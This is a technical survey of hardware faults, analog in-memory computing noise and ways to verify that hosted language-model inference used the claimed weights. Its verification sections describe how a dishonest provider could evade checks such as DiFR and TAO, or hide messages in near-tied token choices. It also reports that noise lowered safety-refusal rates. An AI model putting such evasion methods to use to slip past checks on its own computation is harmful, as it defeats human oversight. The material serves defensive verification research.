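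The tool handles only m = 1. Its bounds would work with several altered parameters, but there are too many combinations to check one by one. The tool also covers only parameter changes, so its proofs don't apply if the processor computes incorrectly or a bit flips in the program's code. The integer program relies on Gurobi, whose rounding produced some of the false certificates described earlier. For float32 networks, the researchers recommend testing for successful attacks instead of proving that none exist, because an exponent flip can nearly always break such a network.

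Even an incomplete result can be useful, because it lists the parameters that might be unsafe. The list can contain as little as 0.01% of the network's parameters, so protecting only those may require much less overhead than protecting all of them.

### Protection while the network runs

Other methods detect or repair faults during use. Some give a mathematical guarantee for a limited set of faults, and others have only a measured detection rate.

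| Protection | Strongest guarantee | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Proof that it corrects one flip per block and detects two | Three or more flips in a block; processor errors |
| Activation range checks | Measured detection rate | Wrong values within the normal range |
| Parity stored in weights (SANAI) | Proof that it corrects up to 12 errors per block if the parity is intact | Flips in unprotected weights; processor errors |
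| Repeated computation | Certain detection when two runs differ on a deterministic system | The same error in both runs; weights already corrupted in memory |

Error-correcting memory is widely available and works without any information about the network. On the cards that Lin and colleagues attacked, it takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Stronger codes could correct more flips but would use more memory and slow programs further. Administrators can also watch the card's count of corrected errors for signs of an attack, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

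A range check flags values inside the network that fall outside the range seen in normal use. It catches a value near 10^38, but many serious errors produce values within the normal range. In the two-neuron classifier at the start of this report, the first neuron computes 2·x1 + x2 and returns a value between 2 and 5. If the highest exponent bit of the weight 2 flips in float32, the weight becomes 0. The neuron then returns x2, which lies between 2 and 3, so a range check misses the error.

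Xia and colleagues use a more flexible check in TrainSDC, their system for protecting training. When several processors train copies of the same model, the system measures how much each block changes the size of the values passing through it, and flags any processor whose measurements differ too much from the others'. This check can miss faults in the queries and keys, so the system computes those values twice.

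SANAI stores its check bits, or parity, inside the model. It measures how much accuracy falls when errors occur in each layer, then protects the highest bits of the weights in the most sensitive layers. It stores the parity in the lowest bits of less sensitive weights, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. This takes no extra memory, but the spare bits can hold parity for only about 48% of the weights. Storing the parity also changes some weights slightly, so a certificate has to apply to the modified network.

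The stronger of SANAI's two codes corrects up to 12 errors in a block of 127 bits. If every bit flips independently with the same known probability, the binomial formula gives the exact chance that a block has too many errors to correct. With a flip rate of 1%, this chance is below one in a billion. Rahaman and colleagues also derive a simpler upper bound, but it is too loose to be useful for this code, because it stays above 10% even when no bits flip.

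In tests on ten image classifiers and ten language models with up to 13 billion parameters, SANAI kept accuracy within about one percentage point of normal at flip rates of up to 12%. This result depends on the assumption that errors hit the protected layers and leave the parity intact. If all 127 bits in each block were subject to a 12% flip rate, about three quarters of the blocks would have more than 12 errors. With intact parity, only the 48 protected bits in a block can be wrong, and more than 12 of them flip in about one block in 300.

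An attacker can choose flips that are far more harmful than random ones. SANAI's key spreads neighbouring weights across different blocks, which makes it hard to overload one block. In one test, 500 chosen flips reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 10.1%, and SANAI restored it to 94.9%. If an attack flips only sign bits and the parity is intact, SANAI is guaranteed to correct every error, because each block protects 12 weights and such an attack can cause at most 12 errors in it.

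Repeating a calculation can detect errors in the processor as well as in memory, but only if two correct runs always give the same bits. With the nondeterministic kernels described earlier, a mismatch may come from ordinary rounding differences. A permanent defect can produce the same wrong answer twice on one processor, so repeating the calculation on a different processor is a better check. If both runs read the same corrupted weight from memory, they will give the same wrong result.

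Running everything twice roughly doubles the computation, but TrainSDC repeats only the query and key calculations and compares 128-bit summaries of the results. Together with TrainSDC's other checks, this slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76% on two small language models. Training stayed close to normal under injected faults, but Xia and colleagues tested only temporary faults, not defective processors like those Ma and colleagues studied.

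Checksums can also catch errors without repeating the whole computation. Suppose a processor multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the vector (1, 1). The correct results are 3 and 7. An engineer can add a third row, (4, 6), the sum of the other two, and its result must equal 3 + 7 = 10. If a fault changes the 7 to 71, the first two results add up to 74, which doesn't match the third row's 10. This test is exact in integer arithmetic, but in floating point it needs a tolerance for rounding and can miss errors smaller than that tolerance. ATTNChecker, described by Xia and colleagues, applies this idea to attention.

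Combining these methods can still leave gaps. Error-correcting memory removes the single flips that BFAVerifier handles best, but it misses some errors of three or more flips in one block. A 16-byte block holds sixteen 8-bit weights, so those flips can alter three different weights, and a mistaken correction can alter a fourth. BFAVerifier's proofs don't apply to such an error because they cover changes to only one parameter.

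## Noise in analog and in-memory computing

An analog chip stores each weight as a physical quantity that nobody can set or read exactly, so it almost never computes with the exact weights intended, whereas a digital processor uses exactly the weights in its memory unless a fault occurs. The analog errors are usually small, but they affect every calculation, and some change from one run to the next.

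Engineers accept these errors because analog chips can save a lot of energy. An ordinary computer uses energy to move weights from memory to the processor. Analog in-memory computing avoids this by multiplying a matrix by a vector inside the memory that holds the weights. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas et al., 2025) cites an estimate that such chips could be up to a thousand times as energy-efficient as GPUs for some language models.

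### How a crossbar multiplies

A crossbar is a grid of memory cells, with one cell wherever a row wire crosses a column wire. Each cell acts as a resistor with an adjustable conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. IBM's chips use phase-change memory, whose cells contain a material that conducts well in crystalline form and badly in glassy form. Electrical pulses change the mix of the two forms and so set the conductance. A multiplication has four steps:

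1. The input converter turns each digital input into a voltage and applies it to one row.
2. In each cell, the current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the cell multiplies an input by a weight.
3. The currents in a column flow together, which adds up the products.
4. The output converter measures each column's current and turns it back into a digital number.

A conductance cannot be negative, so each weight needs at least two cells, and the circuit subtracts one cell's current from the other's. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 512-by-512 array that carries out 262,144 multiplications at once. In this design, every input pulse has the same voltage, and its length represents the size of the input.

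Suppose the inputs 0.75 and 0.4 enter an array with two columns. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to 25 microsiemens (µS), and an input of 1 corresponds to 0.2 volts. Both converters divide the range from 0 to 1 into 127 steps, so the inputs round to 0.748 and 0.402.

| Stage | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.4 and −0.2 | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Exact result | 0.22 | 0.275 |
| Intended conductances | 20 and −10 µS | 5 and 25 µS |
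| Actual conductances | 20.5 and −9.4 µS | 4.6 and 25.3 µS |
| Total current | 2.31 microamperes | 2.72 microamperes |
| Result after the output converter | 0.228 | 0.276 |

The minus signs mark currents that the circuit subtracts. In column 1, the wrong conductances alone would raise the result from 0.22 to 0.232, but the converters' rounding happens to cancel part of that increase.

### Where the errors come from

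To program a cell, the chip sends a pulse, reads the conductance and repeats until the value is close to its target. The remaining difference is the programming error. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) models it as a bell curve with standard deviation

σ = c0·M + c1·|W| + c2·|W|²/M + c3·|W|³/M²,

where W is the weight, M is the largest weight in its column, and the four constants come from measurements. With the constants for a 64-core IBM chip, σ is 1.4% of M for a weight of zero, 3.0% for a weight a tenth as large as M, and about 5% for one half as large. Small weights therefore have the largest relative errors.

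Read noise makes a cell's conductance fluctuate after programming, so the same input can give different results. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) model this fluctuation with a second normal distribution, whose width depends on the conductance, and add a third for noise from the amplifiers and other circuits at the end of each column. In real cells, slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, so two readings taken close together partly share the same error.

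Phase-change cells also lose conductance over time. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, give the formula

G(t) = G(t0) × (t/t0)^−ν,

where G(t0) is the conductance at the first measurement and ν averages about 0.06 in their cells. If the first measurement takes place 25 seconds after programming, an average cell has lost 20% of its conductance by 1,000 seconds and 39% after a day.

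The chip can correct most of this drift by measuring how far the total current has fallen and scaling the outputs up to match. But cells drift at different rates. After a day, a cell with ν = 0.05 keeps 67% of its conductance and one with ν = 0.07 keeps 57%. Applying the same scaling factor to both leaves the first about 8% too high and the second about 8% too low.

Wires have resistance, so the current in a column reduces the voltage across its cells. If 100 microamperes flow through 100 ohms of wire, the loss is 10 millivolts, or 5% of a 200-millivolt signal. The error is deterministic, since the same inputs and conductances always produce the same loss. Luquin and colleagues call it the most significant circuit error and built a fast model that closely predicts it. A verifier could in principle use such a model, but the loss at each cell depends on the other inputs and weights in the column,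 so the array no longer computes a simple weighted sum.

The converters also round and clip values, as quantisation does.

### From a noise model to a probability

Suppose a column has 1,000 cells, every input is 1, and each weight has an independent programming error with a standard deviation of 0.003. Independent errors partly cancel, so the output error grows with the square root of the number of cells. Its standard deviation is

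0.003 × √1000 ≈ 0.095.

If two such columns compute the scores of two classes, the error in the margin has a standard deviation of 0.095 × √2, or about 0.134. An idealised margin of 0.5 is 3.7 times that standard deviation, so if the error is normally distributed, the wrong class gets the higher score with a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

A larger margin reduces this probability but cannot make it zero, because a bell curve has no largest possible value. Capping each weight's error at three standard deviations, or 0.009, would help little, because 1,000 errors in the same direction could still shift a score by 9. Two scores could shift in opposite directions, so a worst-case certificate would need a margin above 18, even though the margin of 0.5 fails only once in 10,000 cases. This low failure rate depends on the errors being independent. If every weight in one column were too high by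 0.003, that column's score would rise by 3.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 also applies to a single input, not to a whole region. Suppose the idealised margin is 0.5 throughout a region in which each of the 1,000 input values can vary by 0.1. An attacker who knows a chip's programming errors can raise the values whose errors favour the wrong class and lower the others. On a typical chip, this adds about 0.34 to the harmful error and leaves a margin of 0.16. About 11% of chips would then misclassify some input in the region.

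### Errors that stay, errors that change and errors that grow

Programming error stays fixed until someone rewrites the chip. In the example, about one chip in 10,000 gets the original input wrong, and that chip gets it wrong every time. An engineer can find such a chip by measuring it. Verifying the network again with the measured weights removes most of the programming error from the calculation.

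Read noise of the same size would instead make every chip fail about once in 10,000 runs. Measuring the chip cannot predict which runs will fail, but taking the majority result of three runs can reduce failures. If errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 3 times in 100 million. The real rate is higher because slow fluctuations can affect all three runs in the same way.

Because of drift, a guarantee holds only for a limited time. Suppose an array computes a score of 2.5 for class A, and a digital circuit gives class B a fixed score of 2. If the cells drift at the average rate without correction, the score for A falls below 2 about 17 minutes after programming. Recalibration makes the guarantee last longer, but it also changes the function that the chip computes, so the certificate has to cover the correction too.

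### Accuracy on physical chips

Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues programmed all 361,722 weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier into phase-change cells. They then read the conductances back at intervals and ran the network in software with those values. The test therefore included programming error, read noise and drift, but not the errors that arise when the array itself does the multiplication.

The network classified 93.75% of test images correctly 25 seconds after programming, compared with 93.87% in software. Without correction, its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. Rescaling each layer's outputs kept accuracy above 92.6% for a day. A more thorough method, readjusting the network's normalisation using 2,600 training images, kept it above 93.5%.

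Lammie and colleagues ran a different CIFAR-10 classifier on IBM's 64-core chip, where the arrays did perform the multiplication. It classified 84.31% of images correctly, compared with 88.42% for the original network in software and 86.56% for a simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights.

*Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (2025) reports a test with a small language model whose 7.1 million weights took up 28.3 million cells. Average accuracy on seven language tasks was 1.8% below the floating-point version. Drift reduced accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, but by less than 1% with recalibration.

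*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023) reports the largest of these physical demonstrations, a speech network with 45 million weights on more than 140 million cells. A language model with 8 billion weights is almost 180 times as large. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) presents a flash-memory design that holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, so 8 billion weights would need about 1,700 square millimetres. For now, the evidence about larger language models comes from simulation.

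### Training a network to tolerate noise

Noise-aware training adds random errors to the weights each time the network processes a batch of training data, then applies the resulting update to the clean weights. The network learns weights for which small errors matter less. Limiting the largest weights also helps, because the programming error of every weight grows with the largest weight in its column.

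Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues trained networks with noise equal to 3.8% of the largest weight. In simulations of a larger image classifier on phase-change memory, this raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points over ordinary training. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) reports that many larger networks, including transformers, can match their floating-point accuracy in simulation after such training.

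Büchel and colleagues extended the method to language models whose original training data they did not have. They generated 20 billion tokens with each model, then trained a noisy copy to match the original model's predictions on that text. They simulated the programming error of the 64-core chip and averaged the results over nine benchmarks.

| Model | Digital | Simulated noise, no retraining | Simulated noise, after retraining |
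|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 70.03% | 62.02% | 66.22% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.49% | 35.68% | 40.91% |

The retrained models did better even though their simulations also included 8-bit converters, which were absent from the simulations in the middle column. Attention and activation functions ran digitally in all of these tests.

Noise-aware training also made the results more consistent. Büchel and colleagues repeated each test with ten different sets of programming errors to simulate ten chips. On a set of maths problems, the standard deviation of Phi-3-mini's accuracy across these simulated chips fell from 8.1 points to 1.0 after retraining.

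Noise also changed how often the models refused harmful prompts. Phi-3-mini refused 82% without noise and an average of 73.3% with it, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. The retrained version averaged 80.7% with noise, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Noise slightly raised the average for the original Llama model, from 77% to 79.1%, but the standard deviation was 8.7 points. A safety test on one analog chip is therefore weak evidence about another chip holding the same model.

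Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, found that networks given ordinary noise-aware training lose accuracy when the noise level in use differs from the level in training, as may happen when a chip warms up or ages. They therefore vary the noise level during training. On CIFAR-10, their method achieved 97.3% of the overall performance of networks trained separately for each noise level, compared with 72.3% for ordinary noise-aware training. These simulations added noise to the values passing between layers, not to the weights.

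Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so some methods leave the main weights unchanged and train a small set of added weights. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) used this approach with reinforcement learning. This raised the accuracy of a simulated analog Llama 3.1 8B from 37.98% to 70.74%, still about 15 points below the digital version. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) also accounts for errors that occur when the training runs on analog hardware.

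*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye et al., 2026) proposes using diffusion language models instead of ordinary ones. An ordinary language model cannot revise a token once it has written it, so one error can affect everything that follows. A diffusion model refines the whole sequence in several passes, and in simulations, more passes narrowed the gap between noisy and noise-free results.

### Keeping the sensitive parts digital

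A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing* moves the most noise-sensitive parts of such a model to digital hardware without retraining. It first moves the dense parts, which process every token, and then the experts whose neurons have the largest weights. The table shows simulated results for OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over eight benchmarks.

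| Digital parts | Share of parameters | Accuracy, normal noise | Accuracy, 2.5 times the noise | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% | 63.17% (no analog noise) | 63.17% (no analog noise) | 10.6 |
| None | 0% | 61.05% | 49.74% | 23,949 |
| Dense parts | 5.4% | 62.02% | 56.71% | 124 |
| Dense parts and an eighth of the experts | 17.0% | 62.38% | 58.60% | 62 |
| Dense parts and a quarter of the experts | 28.7% | 62.50% | 59.60% | 36 |

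Moving 5.4% of the parameters to digital hardware recovers about half of the accuracy lost at normal noise but gives up more than 99% of the fully analog version's energy efficiency. The resulting hybrid is still about 12 times as efficient as the fully digital model.

Attention is especially sensitive to analog noise. It holds less than 4% of OLMoE's parameters, but moving it to analog hardware reduced accuracy more than moving experts that hold 81.5% of the parameters. Rahman and Qian, in *Attention Under Attack*, likewise found that the parts of a transformer most sensitive to analog noise compute attention's queries, keys and values.

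*Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing* also proves a guarantee, but for a much simpler model with one block of experts and two classes. If the programming noise is below a certain limit, the model classifies every possible input correctly with high probability. Moving the right experts to digital hardware raises the limit by a factor of (1 − α)/α, where α is the frequency of the rarer of two relevant tokens. With α = 0.1, the experts left on analog hardware can tolerate nine times as much noise. The theorem ignores converter errors and gives the limit only up to an unknown constant, so it can't certify a particular chip running OLMoE.

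### Whether noise protects against attacks

Noise that makes a network's behaviour hard to predict might also make adversarial examples harder to construct. Lammie and colleagues tested this on the 64-core chip with three attacks. PGD repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, which requires knowing the weights. Square searches at random for useful changes, and OnePixel changes a single pixel. Neither uses the direction that PGD follows.

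They measured how often each attack made the network misclassify an image it had originally classified correctly. All three attacks succeeded less often on the chip than on the digital versions. But noise-aware training and 4-bit weights also made the digital versions more robust than the original network, so analog noise doesn't account for the whole improvement. The researchers also designed the attacks on a software model of the chip, and differences between the model and the chip may have weakened the attacks.

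In a second test, the attacker had full access to the chip. Lammie and colleagues estimated the actual weights from 2,000 multiplications on each array, then used the estimates to guide PGD. They also ran OnePixel directly on the chip. Both attacks succeeded more often than the versions designed on the software model, but less often than attacks on the simulated digital accelerator.

An attacker could reduce the noise further by running each image many times and averaging the results. Averaging 100 runs reduces independent read noise by a factor of ten. Estimating the weights from many multiplications averages out some noise, but the published attack does not average scores or gradients over repeated runs of the same image, so the results do not show how well the chip would resist an attacker who did. Slow fluctuations and drift would make averaging less effective. Lammie and colleagues also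 note that an adversarial image made for one chip may not work on another.

Their simulations also give reason to doubt that unpredictability explains the protection, because programming noise, which was drawn once and then fixed, protected the network about as well as noise that changed during use. A network with fixed errors is deterministic, so an attacker who has measured those errors can attack it like any other network. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to weaken as manufacturers make the chips more accurate.

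Resistance to these attacks does not certify that a network is robust. Randomised smoothing does use noise to obtain certificates, but it adds a known amount of noise to the input, and its theorem does not cover unknown errors in the weights.

### Certificates for inexact weights

One way to certify an analog network is to give every weight a range and prove that the property holds for all combinations of weights within those ranges. BFAVerifier uses a range for one altered weight, but on an analog chip every weight varies at once.

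Variation in the weights makes exact verification harder. With fixed weights, a ReLU network is piecewise linear. If the weights vary too, the solver has to handle products of unknown weights and unknown inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the worst-case difficulty of this problem, and its proof starts from a problem about solving equations over the real numbers. It also notes that one stored weight may appear in many places in a network. In a convolution, for instance, the same wrong conductance affects every position in the image, so those errors are not independent.

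Random noise does not remove the difficulty. One might hope that it would break up the contrived networks that make exact verification slow, but *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that it does not. As part of its argument, the paper proves a simple bound for its own family of networks:

change in output ≤ sum of (influence of each weight × change in that weight).

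The bound holds for every allowed input. Each weight in the hidden layer has an influence of 2, so if 1,000 of them are each off by 0.003, the output changes by at most 6.

Another approach assumes a limit on the overall size of the weight error. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounds how much such an error can reduce the margin. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) calls those bounds pessimistic because they assume the worst possible change in every layer. It instead derives a formula for the smallest weight change that can alter a prediction.

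Even an exact formula of this kind can be too strict for random noise, because random errors rarely point in the most harmful direction. In the example with two columns of 1,000 cells, the smallest error that removes the margin of 0.5 has a length of 0.5/√2000, or about 0.011. A typical programming error has a length of 0.003 × √2000, or about 0.134, which is 12 times as long. A certificate based on length would therefore reject nearly every chip, although only one in 10,000 gets the input wrong.

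### Certificates from repeated runs

A tester can also estimate the failure probability directly. If a chip fails with probability p on each run, n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the tester can state with 99.9% confidence that p is below 0.07%. To show with the same confidence that p is below one in a million, the tester needs about 6.9 million runs without a failure.

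A tester cannot learn how programming errors vary between chips by running one chip repeatedly. Each trial needs a new chip, or the same chip reprogrammed. If ten chips all pass a test, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of such chips would fail it.

Nor do repeated runs on one input cover the other inputs in a region. *PROVEN* (2018) calculates a probability over randomly perturbed inputs instead of guaranteeing the worst case, but it doesn't address noise in the weights. The methods for noisy weights and repeated runs rest on different assumptions:

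| Method | What it can guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges or a size limit for weight errors | The property holds for every input in the region | No error exceeds the limit, including read noise and drift |
| Calculation from a noise model | A maximum failure probability for the inputs it analyses | The model has the right distribution and accounts for errors that occur together |
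| Repeated runs | A maximum failure probability for the tested input, with a stated confidence | The runs are independent, and the chip and its surroundings stay the same |

The experiments on physical chips described here measured accuracy on test data or resistance to particular attacks. None formally verified the network on the chip for every input in a region. Such a proof could start from the measured weights of one chip, but it would also need limits on measurement error and wire resistance, a probability for read noise, and a deadline for recalibrating the chip.

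## Checking that the verified computation is the one that ran

A proof applies only to particular weights, code and settings, even if it models the machine's arithmetic perfectly. A customer who sends prompts to a hosted model receives only text, and usually cannot tell whether the provider used those weights, a smaller model or a more heavily quantised copy. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some scored only 61% to 72% on a measure of how closely their version's use of external tools matched that of the reference version.

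A checker who reran the model and required identical outputs would accuse honest providers of running a different computation, because honest runs differ in their last digits. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), which studies the numerical vectors that search systems use to represent texts, measured differences of about 10^-7 in float32 and 10^-4 in float16 when only the batch size changed. The difference reached 0.03 with an 8-bit method that sets its scale from the whole batch.

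Identifying a model from its output text alone works in some cases but not others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a text classifier almost perfectly distinguished a 4-bit copy of Llama 3 70B from the 16-bit original, but did no better than chance on the 8B model.

### Replaying the answer with the same random seed

DiFR gives the checker more to work with by using the provider's random seed. Serving programs such as vLLM add random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's logit and choose the token with the highest total. The seed fixes the noise. The checker can therefore run the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass and recompute every total. At temperature 1, one position in the answer might look like this:

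| Token | Checker's logit | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| B | 4.20 | 1.08 | 5.28 |
| C | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 |

The score for this position is the highest total minus the total of the token the provider reported. The score is 0 if the provider reported token A, 0.02 if it reported token B, and 1.80 if it reported token C. Ordinary rounding could explain a score of 0.02 but hardly one of 1.80.

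A single token is weak evidence, because more than 98% of tokens match the checker's choice in honest runs, and often over 95% still match when the model is wrongly configured. The checker therefore caps extreme token scores at a high percentile of the scores from honest runs, then averages over many tokens. It flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold also set from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on A100 and H200 GPUs. The table shows how well the method separated honest from altered setups for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. The scores cover only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 meaning chance.

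| Change by the provider | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate values | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The method completely missed the temperature change, as well as a simulated bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random between the two most likely options. Both failures occurred when the checker accepted several types of hardware as legitimate. When the checker used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and software as the provider, it could detect either change within a few thousand tokens.

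### How much honest variation to allow

Every additional setup that the checker accepts as honest lets a dishonest provider change more without being caught. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly with a different program, Hugging Face Transformers, the average score was 0.06, compared with only 0.05 for 4-bit weights. They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest set because a threshold loose enough to accept them would have made real changes much harder to detect.

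A simpler check, which needs no seed, averages how improbable the reported tokens are under the model. It detected the temperature change, but a provider can fool it. When the researchers lowered the temperature of a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B until the average looked normal, the check performed close to chance, while DiFR still detected the 4-bit weights.

A second version of DiFR has the provider send compressed intermediate values along with the text. It detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B from four tokens. But it does not check how the provider chose the tokens, so a provider could write any text and then run the correct model on it to produce matching values.

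At temperature 0 the checker needs no seed, so it can test public services without their help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to the bfloat16 reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but at least two of them used an older prompt template, so a large difference does not prove that a provider degraded the model. A small difference is not conclusive either, since a dishonest provider could serve the full model only at temperature 0.

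Both versions require the model's weights, so customers cannot use them on closed models.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

*TAO* sets a tolerance for each operation inside the model, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. It works as follows:

1. The model's owner publishes cryptographic hashes of the weights and the list of operations, together with the tolerances. To set these, the owner runs sample inputs on several types of GPU, records the percentiles of the differences for each operation, takes the largest value at each percentile and multiplies it by three.
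2. The provider runs the model and posts a hash of the input and output. If nobody objects within a fixed period, the result stands.
3. A challenger who reruns the model and finds too large a difference can open a dispute. The provider divides the model into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the tolerance. They divide that part again, and continue until one operation remains.
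4. Both sides now agree on the inputs to that operation. Its output must lie within a theoretical rounding bound. If it does, the challenger can ask a committee to rerun the operation and vote using the tighter measured tolerance.

The models in the tests had between 1,000 and 5,000 operations, so repeated halving took 11 to 13 rounds. The challenger's reruns took 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once. In 1,000 honest runs, the measured tolerances never caused a dispute.

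The deterministic settings that TAO uses slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3% for an honest provider. The runs with and without these settings both used float32, so this figure excludes any slowdown from using float32 instead of bfloat16.

A dishonest provider could still add small errors to many operations, keeping each error within that operation's tolerance. The researchers simulated this attack by searching for errors that would make a chosen wrong class or token rank first. The ranges below cover targets that started at different distances behind the original top choice.

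| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rounding bound | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Rounding bound that assumes independent errors | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured differences, multiplied by three | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row offer limited reassurance. For Qwen3-8B, the attack reduced the gap between the winning token and the target token by about 2 logits on average, roughly a tenth of the original gap. The targets therefore started around 20 logits behind, while Cooper and colleagues found a median gap of 4 to 19 between the top two tokens. A 2-logit shift could change the answer when the runner-up is close. *TAO* proposes a fixed tie-break rule for such cases, but the attack tests did not include one.

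The system accepts most results without checking them, so it also relies on penalties. If cheating saves a provider one dollar per request and someone checks 5% of requests, the penalty must exceed about 20 dollars to deter cheating.

### Reproducing every bit

A provider could exploit any tolerance to hide a message in its choices between nearly tied tokens, or to process undeclared requests in the same batch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that a checker often needs no tolerance, even without the deterministic kernels described earlier. The provider has to record the GPU type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divides the model among GPUs, and the batch size at each step. With all of these fixed, repeated runs gave identical bits, except with certain integer-weight kernels that use atomic addition.

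The checker does not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for CPUs that imitates each rounding step of four Nvidia GPU types, including how their matrix units cut off small terms. It matched every intermediate value in a feed-forward block of Qwen3-4B on all four. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced GPU matrix multiplication exactly, but multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on a desktop CPU.

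Slow replay can be enough because the checker only has to test a random sample. If one record in a thousand is false, the formula for repeated runs of an analog chip gives 3,200 independently sampled answers a 96% chance of including at least one false record. Cankaya's estimates imply that replaying that many answers in a day would take at least 30 server processors, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. But the 3,200 answers come from only 50 batches. If the provider falsifies whole batches at a time, there are only 50 independent samples and the chance falls to about 5%.

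Replay also has limits. In Cankaya's tests, the batch size stopped affecting the values computed while the model read a prompt longer than about 4,000 tokens, so a verifier could not use those values to detect an undeclared request. The values computed while the model wrote its answer usually still depended on the batch size. The emulator covers only Nvidia GPUs, and Cankaya has not yet extended it to mixture-of-experts models. An honest provider would also fail the check if its processor silently made errors.

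### Cryptographic proofs of a run

A cryptographic proof lets the checker confirm a result without rerunning the model or having its weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights. The provider then expresses the computation as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. The checker tests these equations with random challenges, and a false claim is extremely unlikely to pass.

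Arithmetic modulo a prime can make a wrong total look correct. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 equals 1, so a dishonest provider could present 1 as the sum. *Sable* uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits the numbers in every equation so that neither side of the equation can reach the prime.

Proving floating-point rounding takes many extra equations. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving the main matrix multiplications in one block of a 14-billion-parameter model, for one token, would take 33.87 hours in floating point. The integer version took 95 seconds. Practical systems therefore prove an integer version of the model, and the provider has to serve that version.

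These proofs have become much faster to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists an earlier system, zkLLM, as taking 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, *Sable* reported proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The proof is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

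Converting the model to integers also changes it. On a standard set of texts, the integer version's most probable token matched the bfloat16 model's at only 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, scores on two common benchmarks stayed within 1.7 points of the originals.

*Sable*'s proofs reveal some information about the weights, enough to leak a closed model after about 20,000 proofs. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and, according to *Sable*, proves Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. By default, though, each proof checks only one token and does not check random sampling.

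A faster alternative is for the provider to commit to all the intermediate values and reveal only those on selected paths through the network. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of Llama 2 7B. This check can miss errors outside the selected paths.

### Signed reports from the hardware

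Hardware attestation relies on a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer can check this signature before sending any data. Attestation covers the weights only if the measured software compares their hash with a published one.

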